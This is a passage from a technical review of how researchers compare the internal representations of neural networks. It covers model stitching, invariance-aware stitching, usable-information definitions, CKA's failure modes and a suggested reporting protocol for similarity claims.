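Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases largely because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters. If ten clusters have linearly independent centres, an affine map can send those centres to any ten points, so the connector only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label. When the researchers made the noise clusters more spread out, accuracy fell.

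Researchers agree less about failed stitches. Smith and colleagues argue that we can learn little from them, because training may have missed a good connector. Balogh and Jelasity still regard task loss matching as a suitable way to show that two networks lack functional similarity. A failure seems informative if the researchers have trained the connector thoroughly, for example from several starting points.

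### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to detect whether two networks rely on the same cues. Their method has three steps:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's chosen layer represents it almost exactly like the original image.
2. Train the connector on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target.
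3. Test the combined network on ordinary images.

The sender represents each synthetic image almost identically to its original. If the receiver represents the two differently, its responses to the synthetic images will be the wrong targets for the originals, and the combined network's outputs on ordinary images will differ from the receiver's.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a sender that relied on coloured pixels that revealed the class. In the deep layers, ordinary stitching gave it a high similarity score with a normally trained receiver, but agreement quickly fell to chance under the new method. The method also greatly reduced the connector's tendency to use cues that neither network had seen in training.

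CKA computed on the synthetic images also revealed differences that ordinary CKA missed, so part of the method's benefit comes from the choice of images and not from stitching. But these CKA scores could still differ considerably from the stitching results.

The stricter method can be too strict, rating two networks as different when they agree on every real photograph and differ only on synthetic images that look like noise to a person. One variant also failed to match a large vision transformer to itself. The researchers tested only image classifiers and point out that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check the method against.

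### Similarity for whom?

A more general approach is to say what a representation would be used for. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* starts from a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information in a representation Z about a target Y is

I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss the family can achieve without seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with Z. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer once the other is available. They are representationally similar if the same holds for information about the input.

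The definition makes the choice of predictors explicit. The rectangle explains 75% of the variance in its stretched copy if only rotations and uniform scaling are allowed, and all of it if any linear map is allowed. Allowing more maps cannot lower the score.

The definition also explains why stitching in one direction isn't enough. A layer can always stand in for the next one, since the network computes the next layer from it, but the later layer may have discarded information that the earlier one has. The paper therefore takes the lower of the two directions' scores. In its comparisons of 12,459 pairs of layers, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

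For networks without convolutions, CKA closely followed a measure of how well one representation reconstructs another using rotation and scaling (R² = 0.94). RSA followed it almost as closely (0.91), and SVCCA less closely (0.65). This supports using CKA as a quick substitute for reconstruction in ordinary networks. The experiments didn't include transformers, where massive activations might weaken the relationship.

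Measuring usable information doesn't solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. If colour and shape each predict the label perfectly, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape contain the same information about the label, so they count as functionally similar. The stricter, input-based definition can separate them, but it also penalises differences that don't matter for the task.

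### Which failures each measure resists

The next table combines these results with the earlier ones. Empty cells mean there is no direct evidence. "Stitching" means task loss matching.

| Failure | Linear CKA | Procrustes or NBS | mKNN | Ordinal scores | Stitching | Check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few extreme points | fails | fails | resists with Euclidean distance | resist | | recompute without them |
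| One dominant direction in common | fails | resist better | | resist partly | | remove the direction |
| Missing low-variance information | fails | mostly resist | | | | train a probe |
| Many neurons, few inputs | fails | fail | resists | resist | | debias or calibrate |
| A stretch that later layers undo | fails | resist partly | fails | fail | resists | stitch in both directions |
| Different features that coincide in the inputs | fails (shown for RSA) | | | | fails | break the correlation |
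| Optimisation of the score itself | fails | resist better | | | | test held-out decoding |

CKA's column is the worst partly because researchers have tested CKA the most. *Contravariance Theory* suggests another way to improve CKA, which is to remove redundant and rescaled neurons before the comparison. Under its assumptions, networks with matching essential neurons then get a perfect CKA score, but the method requires knowing which neurons are redundant.

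### A short reporting protocol

A researcher who wants to support a claim with a similarity score could do the following:

1. **State the claim first.** Say whether it concerns geometry, the information available to a particular kind of predictor, or the networks' outputs, and choose the measure to match.
2. **Check for dominance.** Report the first component's share of the variance in each layer. Recompute the score without the most extreme 1% of inputs, and again without the first component.
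3. **Add a measure with different weaknesses.** An ordinal score is a good companion to CKA when outliers are likely, and NBS is a good one when small components matter.
4. **Report baselines.** Give the scores for shuffled inputs, untrained networks, and networks that differ only in their random seed. Also give the numbers of inputs and neurons, since CKA is sensitive to their ratio, as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.
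5. **Change the inputs.** Repeat the comparison within a single category, and on inputs where a suspected cue no longer predicts the label.
6. **Compare behaviour directly.** For any claim about function, report how often the networks give the same output for the same input, including on unfamiliar inputs. If stitching is part of the evidence, run it in both directions and repeat it with clustered noise in place of the sender. If the noise works equally well, the stitch shows only that the sender separates the classes.
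7. **Retest after any selection.** If the score guided the training or the choice of models, layers or inputs, say so and test the result on new data.
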